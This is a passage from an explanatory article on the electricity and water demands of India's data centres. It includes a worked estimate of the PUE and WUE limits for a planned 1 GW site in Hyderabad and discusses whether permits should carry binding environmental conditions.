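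Data centres still use a small share of India's electricity, about 0.5% in 2024 according to Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026). Singh and colleagues expect the share to reach about 3% by 2030. India should have 777 GW of generating capacity by then, roughly 30 times the power ministry's highest estimate for data centres.

Much of India's new generating capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night, while data centres run around the clock. Coal still generates roughly 70% of the country's electricity. Unless operators pay for batteries or another clean source, meeting much of their night-time demand will probably require burning more coal. *Why India must plan for AI data centres' energy and water footprint* (Malik and Elango, 2026) warned a month before the summit that this demand could slow the shift to cleaner power.

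Households may pay for some of the expansion in data centres. Many states offer the centres cheaper land and electricity, and Singh and colleagues warn that badly planned grid connections could raise everyone's electricity tariffs.

### India's water

Estimates of water use are much less reliable. Systemiq estimates that India's data centres used about 150 billion litres in 2024. The Indian research institute TERI expects them to use 358 billion by 2030, according to Das's *Cooling water demand in India's data centres to surge 139% by 2030*. Singh and colleagues give similar totals, but they also say a data centre uses 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt. At that rate, India's 1,500 megawatts of data centre capacity would need only 38 billion litres. The typical large AI data centre described in the playbook uses about a ninth as much per megawatt, which would make the national total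 4 billion.

Some of these estimates may include the water that power stations use. Ghosh and colleagues report that fewer than a third of data-centre operators track their own water use. Compulsory reporting would therefore be useful even before governments agree on limits. A UN initiative aims to make companies' environmental figures public and comparable, according to the United Nations University.

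Even the highest estimate of data centres' water use is tiny compared with what Indian farms use, as CarbonCopy points out. The problem is local, because most of India's data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which Singh and colleagues call the country's most water-stressed cities. Water saved on distant farms doesn't replenish the wells in these cities.

### One gigawatt in Hyderabad

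Hyderabad already has more than 30 data centres, and a company plans to add one of the largest in India, with a capacity of 1 GW. The Pioneer's *Hyderabad's 1-GW data centre raises concerns over power and water use* (2026) notes that the city has limited water and no surplus power.

The experts' limits would make a large difference there. Suppose the computers can draw 1 GW and use 70% of that on average. Over a year they would need 6.1 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 6.1 billion kWh:

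1,000,000 kilowatts × 0.7 × 8,760 hours = 6.1 billion kWh

The first column below uses a PUE of 1.5 and a WUE of 2.2, the median in Singapore, which also has a hot climate. All the emissions figures use 0.7 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, roughly what a grid as reliant on coal as India's produces.

| | No limits | Limits for 2027 | Limits for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total electricity | 9.2 TWh | 7.4 TWh | 7.4 TWh |
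| Carbon dioxide | 6.4 million tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes |
| WUE | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Water | 13.5 billion litres | 6.1 billion litres | 1.5 billion litres |

Without limits, this site would use about a fifth of the 45 TWh that TERI expects all Indian data centres to use in 2030. It would also use enough water to supply about 370,000 people at 100 litres a day each. The 2035 limit would reduce its water use to enough for about 42,000 people.

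The two limits may conflict in a hot city with little water. Ghosh and colleagues accept that a data centre in such a place should save water even if its PUE rises, which is hard to reconcile with a cap of 1.2. A permit would have to specify which limit takes priority.

Both limits are also ratios, so a company could meet them and still double its use of electricity and water by building a second data centre. To limit the total, the government would have to decide how much power and water each area can spare and stop approving sites once it has allocated that amount.

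### Cheaper AI or conditions on permits

India's organisers mainly valued efficiency because it makes AI affordable. The summit's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* describes efficiency as "a foundation for innovation and accessibility". Modi had told the Paris summit that AI models should be efficient in size and in their need for data and resources. India's governance guidelines also encourage "lightweight" models, according to the Press Information Bureau.

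The argument for small, specialised models is sound for many uses. The playbook estimates that they are 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than oversized general ones, so hospitals and start-ups have a financial reason to use them without being forced to. The Indian company Qure AI makes software for reading medical scans that can run inside a hospital, so a clinic with a poor internet connection can use it.

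But saving money only encourages companies to conserve what they pay for. An operator with a large electricity bill has good reason to buy efficient chips, but much less reason to protect its neighbours' groundwater or avoid coal power when coal is cheaper. India also wants cheap AI to spread to hundreds of millions of people, so in making its argument it practically assumes that total use will grow.

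Others therefore want conditions attached to data centre permits. Praveen Ramamurthy, a water-recycling expert at the Indian Institute of Science, wants the government to require treated or non-potable water for cooling and to have new projects built where water is less scarce, according to the BBC's *India's data centre boom confronts a looming water challenge*. Singh and colleagues also want binding rules. They point out that India's 2023 guidelines for green data centres carry no penalties, and that companies can build without a comprehensive environmental assessment because the assessment rules don't explicitly cover data centres.

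Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior minister for the environment and foreign affairs, told Parliament in August that data centres with more than 20,000 square metres of built-up area need environmental clearance as construction projects. Officials consider the availability of fresh water and plans for recycling it, according to IANS's *Large AI data centres require environmental clearance* (2026). The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres* reported that there is no separate category for AI data centres. Floor area is a poor measure of their impact, because a small building full of AI chips can use more power than a large warehouse.

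In the same answer, the minister said the summit's resilience group had been set up to examine energy efficiency and water management. The group had already finished its main work, and its recommendations were voluntary.

Strict conditions could deter some investors, but investors have also run into trouble without clear rules. In August, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Indian states begins to tighten screws on data centers* that the money reaching projects had fallen sharply since June, as courts, residents and state governments raised questions about environmental clearance, water and the grid. A company might prefer to know strict conditions before buying land than to face a dispute afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues suggest making such conditions attractive by approving projects faster in areas with spare renewable power and little water stress.

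States may move first. In September, Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, had a new data-centre policy for 2026 to 2031. Kava and Karunakaran report in *Karnataka's new data centre policy puts water, energy in focus* that the state wants to greatly expand its capacity, but with tighter checks on power and water.
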